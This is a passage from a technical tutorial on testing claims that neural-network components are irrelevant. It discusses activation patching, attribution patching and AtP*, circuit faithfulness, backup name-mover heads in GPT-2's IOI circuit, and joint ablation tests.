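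Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings (vectors that represent words) of its key tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with too little noise, even at a level just below the one in the study that popularized the method, the model can still recover the right answer. Too much noise creates inputs unlike anything the model has processed.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with swapping one token for a similar one. They patched each head of GPT-2 small in turn on 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the metric, they detected these heads from the published circuit:

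| Type of head | Role | Token swap | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Copies a name to the output | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Negative name mover | Works against the right name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-inhibition | Steers name movers away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate token | Detects the repetition | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction | Also helps detect the repetition | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

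Each method found a different set of six of the 13 heads. A researcher using either method alone who treated every undetected head as irrelevant would have been wrong about seven. Noise also gave one duplicate-token head the wrong sign, suggesting that the head hurt performance when earlier evidence showed that it helped. This head normally attends from the second mention of the name to the first, but noise largely removed that pattern. Zhang and Nanda recommend token swaps because these give the model ordinary sentences.

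### Breaking a working run or restoring a broken one

The tester can insert a corrupted value into a clean run (noising) to test whether the original value was necessary for the behavior, or insert a clean value into a corrupted run (denoising) to test whether restoring that value is sufficient.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are represented there. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head has no effect, because the neuron's input still lacks "Peace".

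A null result from denoising therefore doesn't show that a component is irrelevant. Someone who relied on that result would delete the head and lose the behavior. Calling a component irrelevant means that altering it in the intact model wouldn't change the behavior, so noising is the appropriate test. Noising can also miss a component if another one supplies the same information.

### What the metric leaves out

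Let r be the right answer and r′ a wrong one. Zhang and Nanda compare three metrics:

```
Logit difference:   logit(r) − logit(r′)
Probability:        P(r)
KL divergence:      KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) )    over all tokens t
```

In the last line, P is the intact model's probability distribution over the next token, and Q is the altered model's. KL divergence is 0 only if P and Q are identical.

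A component that raises both logits equally does not change the logit difference. On IOI, this is often an advantage, because it excludes components that merely make a name more likely to come next. But a null result is then evidence only about the choice between the two names, and deleting the component might still make the model stop producing names.

Changes in a logit can be hard to see in the probability when it is near 0 or 1. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring probability can also make it hard to detect components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already pushed the probability of "John" close to 0, restoring a head that lowers it further barely changes it. This may be why Zhang and Nanda, using token swaps, found only one of the two negative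 name movers when they measured probability, but both when they measured logit difference.

Accuracy is an even coarser measure. Many components usually contribute to an answer, so removing one may not change the top-ranked token, even if it greatly reduces that token's lead over the alternatives.

KL divergence covers the whole output, so it is usually the safest of the three for an irrelevance claim, but it gives little weight to rare tokens. Suppose an ablation raises the probability of a harmful first word from one in a million to one in 10,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.0001, although the word has become 100 times as likely and its logit has risen by about 4.6 relative to the others. If a rare output matters, the tester has to measure it directly.

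### Attribution patching

Patching every component separately takes one run of the model for each. Counting each neuron at each position, a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neurons to test in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2022, estimates all the effects at once:

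```
estimated effect of n  =  ( n(x_noise) − n(x_clean) ) · ∂L/∂n     at x_clean
```

The term in parentheses is the change patching would make to component n. The gradient ∂L/∂n is the rate at which the metric L changes as n begins to change. Their product is a first-order approximation of patching's effect on L, which assumes that L keeps changing at that rate all the way to the patched value. For a pair of prompts, two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give an estimate for every component.

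Researchers usually patch only the components with the largest estimated effects. This catches overestimated effects but leaves small estimates unchecked, so the remaining errors are false claims of irrelevance. Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes of these errors.

When a head's attention is saturated, with nearly all of it on one token, a small change to the attention score barely changes the attention weight, so the gradient is close to 0. A large change can still shift attention to another token. When only one score varies, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−s). At a score of 8, the attention weight is 0.9997 and the gradient is 0.000335. Patching the score to −2 lowers the weight by 0.88, but the gradient's linear estimate is a drop of 0.0034, about 260 times too small.

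The toy network has the same problem at unit c. On the input (0.5, 0.5), the value entering c's ReLU is −0.9, where the gradient is 0. Patching in the value 0.1 from the input (1, 1) raises y by 1, but the estimate is 0. If the tester patches c's output instead, the estimate is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which is exact. Kramár and colleagues likewise measure neurons after the nonlinearity.

For attention, they recompute the attention weights with the patched query or key (the two vectors whose dot product gives the attention score) and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two additional runs, and it removed most of the false negatives among attention components in their example on the language model Pythia-12B.

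A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can partly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +5 and the indirect effect is −4, for a total of +1. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 25%, it gives −5, and the estimated total is 0, which hides the component's real effect.

The remedy, called GradDrop, recalculates the estimate once for each layer with the gradient through that layer blocked, then adds up the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in this example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 5, and the final estimate is 5/11, or about 0.45. That is still too low, but it may be large enough to prompt someone to check the component. Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching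 with both corrections AtP*.

Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts, so averaging over many prompts makes GradDrop less useful. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For a distribution of prompts, they recommend the attention correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### Testing whether AtP* missed anything

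AtP* can still miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues provide a diagnostic that bounds the effect size of any component it missed. In an ordinary significance test, the null hypothesis is that a component has no effect. A small or noisy experiment often fails to reject that hypothesis, which makes the component look irrelevant. The diagnostic's null hypothesis is instead that AtP* missed at least one component with an effect of θ or more, so the tester has to collect enough data to reject it.

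1. Rank all components with AtP* and set aside the top K, which the tester can patch one at a time. Kramár and colleagues used K = 1,024.
2. Draw a pair of prompts, and draw a random subset of components by including each with a small probability p, such as 0.01 or 0.03.
3. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the metric. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
4. For each remaining component, compute the average change over the subsets that contained it (m₊) and over those that did not (m₋). The difference estimates the component's own effect.
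5. Compute the statistic below, where s is the standard error of the difference, and use Welch's t-test to obtain a p-value.
6. Take the largest p-value among the remaining components. If it is below 0.01, reject the null hypothesis at the 99% confidence level.
7. Find the smallest θ for which this works. It is an upper bound on the effect of any missed component.

```
t = ( θ − |m₊ − m₋| ) / s
```

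Suppose the averages for one component are 0.30 and 0.26, and s is 0.02. For θ = 0.1, t is 3 and the p-value is about 0.001, so an effect of 0.1 is very unlikely. For θ = 0.05, t is 0.5 and the p-value is about 0.3, so we can't rule out an effect that large. With a large sample, the 99% bound is about 0.087.

Testing thousands of components usually requires a correction for multiple comparisons, because some will pass by chance. Step 6 doesn't need one because it requires every component to pass. If any component has an effect of θ or more, it has at most a 1% chance of passing, so the chance that they all pass is also at most 1%.

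The bound rests on three assumptions. The first is that effects are nearly additive, so patching a subset has about the same effect as the sum of its members' individual effects. Kramár and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if components don't interact. If they interact in pairs, the bias is p times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others. For example, if a component has an effect of 0.3 and its interactions add up to −10, the expected estimate at p = 0.03 is 0.3 − 0.03 × 10 = 0, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the component is irrelevant. With a million components, even p = 0.01 means patching about 10,000 at once, so many interactions could contribute to the bias. Since this bias grows in proportion to p, a tester can look for it by repeating the procedure with a different p.

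Even an unbiased bound applies only to components patched one at a time, so it would not reveal a pair like a and b in the toy network.

The t-test also assumes that the measured changes are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to hold in the data they inspected, and they suggest that a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed changes, may be more reliable. But if a component matters only on very rare prompts, the sample may contain none of them, and then no statistical method can detect the component's effect from that sample.

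The third assumption is that the prompts come from a fixed distribution. The bound limits only the average effect over that distribution, and positive and negative effects can cancel in the average. Kramár and colleagues saw components in the IOI task that responded only to one particular name. Averaging over prompts with many names makes such a component look unimportant, even though it may be essential whenever that name appears.

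### A second-order correction

Attribution patching uses only the slope of the metric, so an obvious improvement is to include its curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

```
true effect − estimate  =  ½ δᵀHδ + remainder
```

Here δ is the change that patching makes to the component, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. H is far too large to compute in full, but a second backward pass gives the product Hδ, which is enough to calculate the first term. Adding that term to the estimate gives the corrected value.

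The correction must use the curvature of the whole network after the component. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

The method was tested on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column shows the error when δ is divided into five equal steps and each step is corrected separately.

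| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On Pythia-410M, a single step increased the error because δ was too large for the approximation. On factual questions, even five steps left errors of about half the range. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, the median error for attention heads was 4.4% with plain attribution patching, 2.9% with Zhang and Wang's own implementation of AtP*, and 1.0% with the one-step correction.

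Zhang and Wang also provide a reliability score, the size of the correction relative to the estimate:

```
R = |δᵀHδ| / ( 2 · |estimate| )
```

On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%. This threshold flagged 40% of all components, and 36% of those had estimates that far off. These figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged components also had estimates off by more than 50%. That rate may be acceptable for choosing which components to patch, but it is too high for declaring thousands of unflagged components irrelevant.

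The reliability score can help in cases like head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, a duplicate-token head. It had the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who kept only the top 20 would have dropped it. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

In the earlier example of the saturated attention score, the attention weight changed by −0.88, but the linear estimate was −0.0034. Correcting the estimate with one second-order step gives −0.020, which is still 44 times too small, although the reliability score of 5 clearly indicates a problem. Five steps give −0.95, an error of 8%.

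With five steps, the estimate for the value entering unit c's ReLU is still 0, because the slope and curvature are both 0 at every point evaluated (−0.9, −0.7, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1). Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume a smooth metric, and a ReLU is not smooth. Their procedure flags every estimate of exactly 0, but finding the effect requires actually patching the value.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang and Wang, with Minxing Zheng, instead patch a few well-chosen components exactly and use the errors they find to correct the estimates for the others. This can work because a few components account for most of the error, the errors on a prompt tend to go in the same direction, and each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. A correction learned on one task may therefore fail on another.

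### When a better score goes to a worse circuit

All the corrections above aim to reproduce the results of actual patching, which can itself mislead, particularly when a researcher replaces everything outside a circuit. The usual score for a circuit is its faithfulness, or how closely its output matches the intact model's after the replacement. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the better of two circuits of the same size gets the higher score.

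They used four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI, for which other researchers had published circuits. For each circuit, they measured two quantities:

- **Faithfulness** is the negative KL divergence between the intact model and the circuit on 100 validation prompts, with resampled, mean or zero values outside the circuit.
- **Held-out behavior** is how often the circuit gives the intact model's answer on 100 other prompts, always with resampled values outside it. (For one task, which asks for a later year, it is how often the circuit gives a valid year.)

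A misranking occurs when one circuit has higher faithfulness but worse held-out behavior than the other.

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues randomly replaced some components of the published circuits with others, then compared the resulting circuits with one another. In the second, they compared circuits found by four automated discovery methods. The table gives the share of misranked pairs, as a range over the four tasks for the edited circuits and over the four methods for the discovered ones.

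| Circuits | Resampled values | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited versions of published circuits | 4.4–7.8% | 6.2–24.7% | 18.6–53.4% |
| Found by discovery methods | 13.2–24.4% | 18.8–46.2% | 37.6–44.1% |

Under resampling, many of the misranked circuits were close in quality. In misranked pairs of discovered circuits, the circuit with the better score did worse on held-out prompts by an average of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the method. With 100 test prompts, an agreement rate of 98% has a standard error of roughly 1 point, so some of these pairs may not differ at all. With zeros, the gaps were sometimes much larger. In misranked pairs of edited circuits on the year task, the circuit with the better score was worse by an average of 25.5 points.

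The held-out measure isn't neutral either, because it uses resampling. A circuit scores worse if it works well when the rest of the model is set to zero but badly when the rest takes values from other prompts. Part of the increase in the last two columns therefore reflects differences between replacement methods, and it doesn't show that resampling is the right one. Those differences are still a problem for an irrelevance claim, because if the rest of the model didn't matter, the choice of replacement would have little effect.

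Using several metrics was only a partial safeguard. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons of discovered circuits (8.5%), the worse circuit scored better on KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference alike.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to "context distortion". The components inside a circuit still take input from those outside it, so replacing the outside values changes how the circuit itself works. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's values outside the circuits, without changing the circuits themselves. They tried up to 50 random selections of values for each pair and checked the successful ones on new prompts. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection made the better circuit score as more faithful. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. This shows that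 values outside the circuit can affect which circuit scores better, but not that restoring values generally repairs the ranking, because they searched for selections that worked.

### What a null result supports

A null result supports a claim about only one replacement, one metric and one set of prompts. For example, a tester might report that replacing the output of head 7 in layer 12 with its average over a stated dataset produced an average KL divergence of 0.002 and a maximum of 0.03 on 500 prompts from that dataset. Concluding that "head 7 is irrelevant" would add claims that nobody tested. Unlike a certificate for a range of patched values, the result doesn't cover other replacement values. It also doesn't cover prompts outside the sample, or what happens when components that might compensate for the head are also removed.

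Before relying on a null result, the tester should check that the experiment could have detected an effect, for example by applying the same replacement, metric and prompts to a component known to matter. Zhang and Nanda's experiment on IOI was in effect such a check, and it missed seven of 13 known heads. At that detection rate, finding no effect for another head would be only weak evidence that it is irrelevant, even on IOI prompts.

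## Finding components that matter only when others are removed

In the toy network, an exact solver can prove that a and b are each removable, but each proof assumes that the other unit still runs. If an engineer acts on both proofs and deletes both units, y becomes 10c, which is almost always 0. The damage comes entirely from an interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects leave out:

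```
interaction of a and b  =  joint effect − effect of a − effect of b  =  x1 − 0 − 0  =  x1
```

Language models contain such groups too. In self-repair, removing one component changes what later components do in a way that preserves much of the behavior. Tom McGrath and others described this in a Chinchilla model in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. Because of self-repair, tests that remove one component at a time can make both a component and its backups look irrelevant.

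### The backups in the indirect object circuit

The best-documented case is GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task from the previous section. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behavior to 26 attention heads. Three of these, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer), are name movers, which copy the right name to the output.

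To check for name movers they had missed, Wang and colleagues removed the three they had found, all at once. The logit difference between the right and the wrong name fell by only 5%. They then searched the damaged model for heads that directly affect the output and labeled the top eight "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these closely resemble name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two mostly copy the wrong name. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

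In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the heads' outputs to zero and measured how the effects combine. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

A tolerance of 0.5 allows removing either group, but not both. Testing groups instead of single heads therefore helps only if some group contains both the primary heads and their backups.

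The eight backups also don't account for all of the compensation, since half of the logit difference survives the removal of all 11 heads. Gong and colleagues measured how strongly each group of heads writes directly toward the right name. Removing the name movers reduced this direct contribution by 2.52. The backups' contribution rose by 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39. About half of the compensation came from heads outside the documented list. Those heads include the negative name movers, which normally push toward the wrong name.

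The MLPs follow the same pattern. The model still performed well when Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP after the first layer, but it could not do the task when they removed all of them at once.

### A circuit can pass the usual test without its backups

Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit that left out the backups and the negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was within 0.46, so the simpler circuit was better if judged by faithfulness alone.

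They therefore added a completeness test. For every group K of components in the circuit, the circuit without K should perform about as well as the full model without K. The simpler circuit fails this test when K is the set of name movers, because only the full model still has their backups.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such groups, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. Random groups and whole classes of heads showed only small gaps for the larger circuit. A greedy search, which built K one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of the groups it found mixed heads from several classes, so an analyst probably wouldn't have thought of them.

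### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method, published in July 2026, looks for backups by removing the known mechanism first. The analyst supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and the method scores every other component u:

```
score(u)  =  size( z(−S) − z(−S, −u) )  −  size( z − z(−u) )
```

z is the intact model's logits, and the terms in parentheses name the components removed. The first size is the effect of removing u when S is already gone, and the second is the effect of removing u from the intact model. To compute a size, Gong and colleagues take the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, and average it over prompts. Like KL divergence, this measure gives almost no weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns very low probability. A backup that affects only a rare output would therefore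 score close to 0.

In the toy network, let S be unit a:

| Unit | Change in y from removing it, with a present | Change in y, with a gone |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | x1 |
| c | 10c | 10c |
| d | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 0 |

Only b gets a positive score. Unit c matters a great deal, but it matters equally in both columns, and the subtraction removes it.

Gong and colleagues prove that tests of single components in the intact model can miss such a backup. Their example is a model whose output contains the term q + (1 − q)·b, where q is 1 while the primary set works and 0 when it is removed. While q is 1, b is multiplied by 0, so removing b has no effect and the derivative with respect to b is 0. The same is true of a component n that isn't connected to the output. If b and n also have the same activation, any score based only on activation, derivative and ablation effect is the same for both. When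 q is 0, the output depends on b but not on n.

Units b and d are a second example. Both output 0 on every input, the derivative of y with respect to each is 1, and deleting either one changes nothing.

The proof covers only those three measurements, taken for each component separately. Other evidence from the intact model can still distinguish the two. Anyone who reads the toy network's weights can see that b computes x1 − a. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues could rank the backups well using only how much attention each head paid to the right name, but this requires already knowing what a name mover does.

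### What the score adds up

By a second theorem, if S contains three heads, the change in u's effect when S is removed is exactly the sum of seven interactions: u with each head, u with each pair, and u with all three. The comparison gives this total from two measurements per candidate, so the seven terms don't have to be measured separately.

Interactions can also cancel in the total. If u has an interaction of +1 with one primary head, −1 with another, and no other interactions, the sum is 0, even though removing only the first head would make u matter. A score of 0 is therefore evidence only about u's effect when all of S is removed.

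### How well it finds the backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would have an average AUC of 0.5.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 |
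| Removing each head after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Even when the AUC is high, some backups can rank low enough to be wrongly declared irrelevant. Only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were in the top 20. Dividing the two sizes instead of subtracting them worked better on this task, with an AUC of 0.984 and all eight backups in the top 20. An analyst who wants to rule out backups should probably compute both the ratio and the difference, and check many more heads than the number of backups expected.

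The method depends on the primary set, which the analyst has to supply. Supplying only one of the three name movers, the one ranked first by ablation effect, was enough for an AUC of 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered it to 0.74. Gong and colleagues also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Using these as the primary set gave an average AUC of about 0.40, worse than chance. The method can't help someone who has not yet found the main mechanism, and an analyst can't tell from the ranking that the primary set is wrong.

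Gong and colleagues then added the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked backups. They measured incompleteness as the difference between how the circuit and the full model respond when the name movers are removed. Adding the heads lowered incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. But this tests only one choice of K, the name movers, while the original completeness test covers every choice. Adding eight heads chosen only for their effect after the removal instead lowered incompleteness to 0.18, though only one was a documented backup. Low incompleteness therefore doesn't show that the circuit contains the right heads.

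The evidence from other behaviors and models is weaker. Across four mechanisms, the scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head contributed to repair. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the main induction heads (which continue repeated sequences) together with ten heads chosen by each method. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random ones in all eight models, averaging 6.7 times as much. Those chosen by attribution patching with GradDrop, which chooses heads without removing the primary set first, averaged 6.9 times as much.

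### Every ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) offers a different explanation of self-repair. It argues that the compensating components already opposed the primary signal in the intact model. On this account, ablation weakens the signal and the opposition weakens with it, which looks like repair.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Any value v that replaces a core neuron's activation then corresponds to a dose:

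```
λ = 2(m − v) / Δ
```

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on this one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information about truth, and −1 replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on the other statement.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past a full swap. On the false statement it gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the original signal. So zero ablation doesn't simply remove the neuron's information, and the dose differs from prompt to prompt. Mean ablation has the same problem when the two activations are close, because Δ is then small.

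For each later component r, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much the verdict's logit margin falls when r takes its value from the other statement. They fitted a straight line:

```
contribution of r  =  own + γ·λ
```

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay. One Gemma neuron has own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73 on true statements. It lowers the margin by 1.06 in the intact model and by 0.33 at a dose of 0, but raises the margin by 0.40 at a dose of −1. Someone who saw only the intact and ablated models might conclude that the neuron had compensated for the ablation.

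Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues picked the 81 because their weights write words about truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the whole network. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two doses in between fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. A quadratic curve predicted them better, so the response is smooth and roughly, but not exactly, linear.

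Counterweights are a particular hazard for pruning because deleting one from the intact model can improve the score. A method that removes whatever seems harmful would therefore remove it early, and the model would lose some of its protection against damage to the core.

### What would decide between the two accounts

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the IOI circuit, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. The intervention can reach the ten heads in later layers. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. A negative name mover, head 10.7, had by far the steepest slope. Only four of the seven are among the eight backups that Gong and colleagues count. Two other backups, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and the last two are in the same layer as the core, where the intervention can't reach them.

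Both accounts imply that effects in the intact model don't predict the effect of removing components together. In both, normalization, which rescales the residual stream after a component is removed, is not the main cause of the compensation. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, the backups' effects still grew about 80% as much. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling.

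Some of Gong and colleagues' data even fit the rival account's straight line. As they weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average effect of removing one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. But the initial effect is positive, so the average backup already helps a little in the intact model. For these heads, "opposition" can mean only that their contribution shrinks as the name movers' signal grows.

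A straight line doesn't rule out a dormant backup either. If an experimenter scales unit a by a factor s between 0 and 1, b outputs (1 − s)·x1. This is a straight line in s, even though b outputs zero in the intact network, where s = 1.

A better test would be to strengthen the primary signal beyond its normal level. A dormant backup would stay at zero, as b does when a exceeds x1, while a counterweight's contribution would keep falling. Ahmad and colleagues tested only doses that weakened or reversed the signal.

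Head 10.6 is the obvious component to examine first. Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, when they removed the name movers, while Ahmad and colleagues found no clear slope. However, Gong and colleagues set three name movers to zero and measured what the head writes directly to the output, whereas Ahmad and colleagues swapped two name movers and measured the head's total effect. Ahmad and colleagues did find a slope for all ten heads under a different reference convention. Applying both measurements to both interventions would show whether the disagreement is real. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that become active only under ablation.

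Someone deciding what to delete doesn't need to wait for the answer, because under either account they have to remeasure the effect of removing a component once other components are gone.

### AND, OR and additive arrangements

Whether a test detects a component also depends on how the component's output combines with the outputs of other components. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, AND, OR and additive, and build each from a ReLU. In the AND and OR rows below, A1 and A2 are 1 when present and 0 when removed. In the additive row, A2 is 1.5 when present.

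| Arrangement | Output | Both | Only A1 | Only A2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(A1 + A2 − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − A1 − A2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | ReLU(A1 + A2) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Noising starts from the "Both" column and removes one input, which changes the output in the AND and additive arrangements but not in OR. Denoising starts from "Neither" and restores one input, which changes the output in the OR and additive arrangements but not in AND. Chen and colleagues therefore run both. They classify a connection as AND if only noising finds it, as OR if only denoising finds it, and as additive if both do. They note that other arrangements, such as XOR, don't fit this scheme.

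On IOI, the connections they classified this way behaved as expected. For OR pairs, the effect on the output (measured by KL divergence) was 0.28 with both connections, 0.27 with either one alone and 0 with neither. For AND pairs, it was 0.50 with both and at most 0.04 with only one. OR connections mostly came from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

Most circuit discovery methods use only noising, so they tend to miss OR connections. A greedy search keeps only one branch of each OR, because the second branch becomes essential once the search has deleted the first. Gradient methods such as attribution patching evaluate each connection with all the others present, so they can miss both branches.

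Denoising can also miss a component that matters only when another is removed, because it restores the value the component had in the intact run. In the toy network, unit b's value in that run is 0, so restoring it has no effect, even though b would supply x1 if it were allowed to recompute. Denoising can find two branches that are both active in the intact model, but finding a dormant backup requires removing the primary component and letting the backup recompute.

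### An order for joint tests

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are about 2 × 10^43 possible sets of heads to remove. Testing all pairs would take 10,296 removals and testing all triples 487,344, but neither would remove all the name movers and their backups at once, which number 11. An engineer who wants to delete one particular set has to test only that set, but the number of combinations is a problem for anyone claiming that a component plays no part in a behavior, whatever else is removed.

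The following order begins with the tests that need the least computation:

1. **Remove everything on the deletion list at once.** If the behavior changes by more than the tolerance, the list is wrong. If it doesn't, the result supports deleting that exact list on the tested inputs. It doesn't support deleting only part of the list, since two components on it may cancel each other.
2. **If that fails, delete one component at a time.** The greedy search described earlier does this, and it keeps one branch of each OR.
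3. **Remove the proposed circuit and keep the rest.** If the rest is irrelevant, the behavior should disappear. In the toy network, removing the circuit {a, c} leaves y = x1, which immediately reveals b. On IOI, Chen and colleagues removed the 500 connections that a gradient method ranked highest. The model was still right 61% of the time when the ranking used only noising, and 38% when it used both directions.
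4. **Remove the known mechanism and score every other component.** This takes two runs per component, plus two shared ones. Repeat it with parts of the primary set, because interactions can cancel in the total. The weights can suggest where to look first: in the true-or-false experiments, components whose input weights aligned with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82.
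5. **Remove the top-scoring components together with the primary set.** If the joint effect is clearly larger than the sum of the separate effects, add them to the primary set and return to step 4. The effects measured in the intact model can be reused. One round would not have been enough on IOI, where half of the logit difference survived the removal of all 11 heads.
6. **Search for the most damaging group.** Start with the components believed irrelevant, and repeatedly add to the removed group whichever component increases the damage most. Compare the result with the same removal when the supposedly irrelevant components stay in place. Wang and colleagues found their largest gaps with a greedy search of this kind, after random groups and whole classes had suggested that the circuit was complete.

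The first two steps are enough to decide whether to delete a fixed list of components, provided that the tested inputs are the ones that matter. The other four steps can refute the stronger claim but can't prove it, because removing an untested group might do more damage. If the network is small enough for a verifier, searching for blocking sets can settle the question for groups up to a chosen size.

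## Checking whether the claim holds when the inputs change

The joint tests in the previous section and the ablation tests before them use prompts chosen in advance, but a deployed model receives other prompts. Any difference between the inputs used to establish an irrelevance claim and those the model later receives is a distribution shift. Some claims hold under much larger shifts than others.

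### What a certificate covers

A certificate still holds when the input distribution shifts within its domain, even if an attacker sends only the worst inputs in that domain. It guarantees nothing about inputs outside the domain.

Interval bounds proved that unit d in the toy network is always off when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Unit d switches on when x1 + x2 exceeds 2.5. If the inputs can range from 0 to 2, d is on in a triangle that covers 28% of the input square. Deleting d would then change y by 0.14 on average and by up to 1.5.

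The proof for unit e still holds on the larger square, because it needs only the fact that a equals x1 whenever x1 is not negative. Unit e would first switch on when x1 falls below −0.5. Two certificates for the same domain can therefore fail at different places, so it helps to record which limits each proof relies on. For d, the only limit that matters is x1 + x2 ≤ 2.5.

A deployed system can easily enforce a limit on two numbers or on the length of a prompt, but it is harder to restrict inputs to "ordinary photographs" or "English prompts about places". The input-robust circuits described earlier have even narrower domains, and almost any new photograph lies outside them.

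### How much a mean effect can grow

For claims about averages, the size of the shift matters. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the old distribution P, and q(x) its probability under the new distribution Q. Suppose that no input is more than R times as likely under Q as under P. Then:

```
E_Q[Δ]  =  Σ q(x)·Δ(x)
        =  Σ ( q(x)/p(x) )·p(x)·Δ(x)
        ≤  R · Σ p(x)·Δ(x)
        =  R · E_P[Δ]
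```

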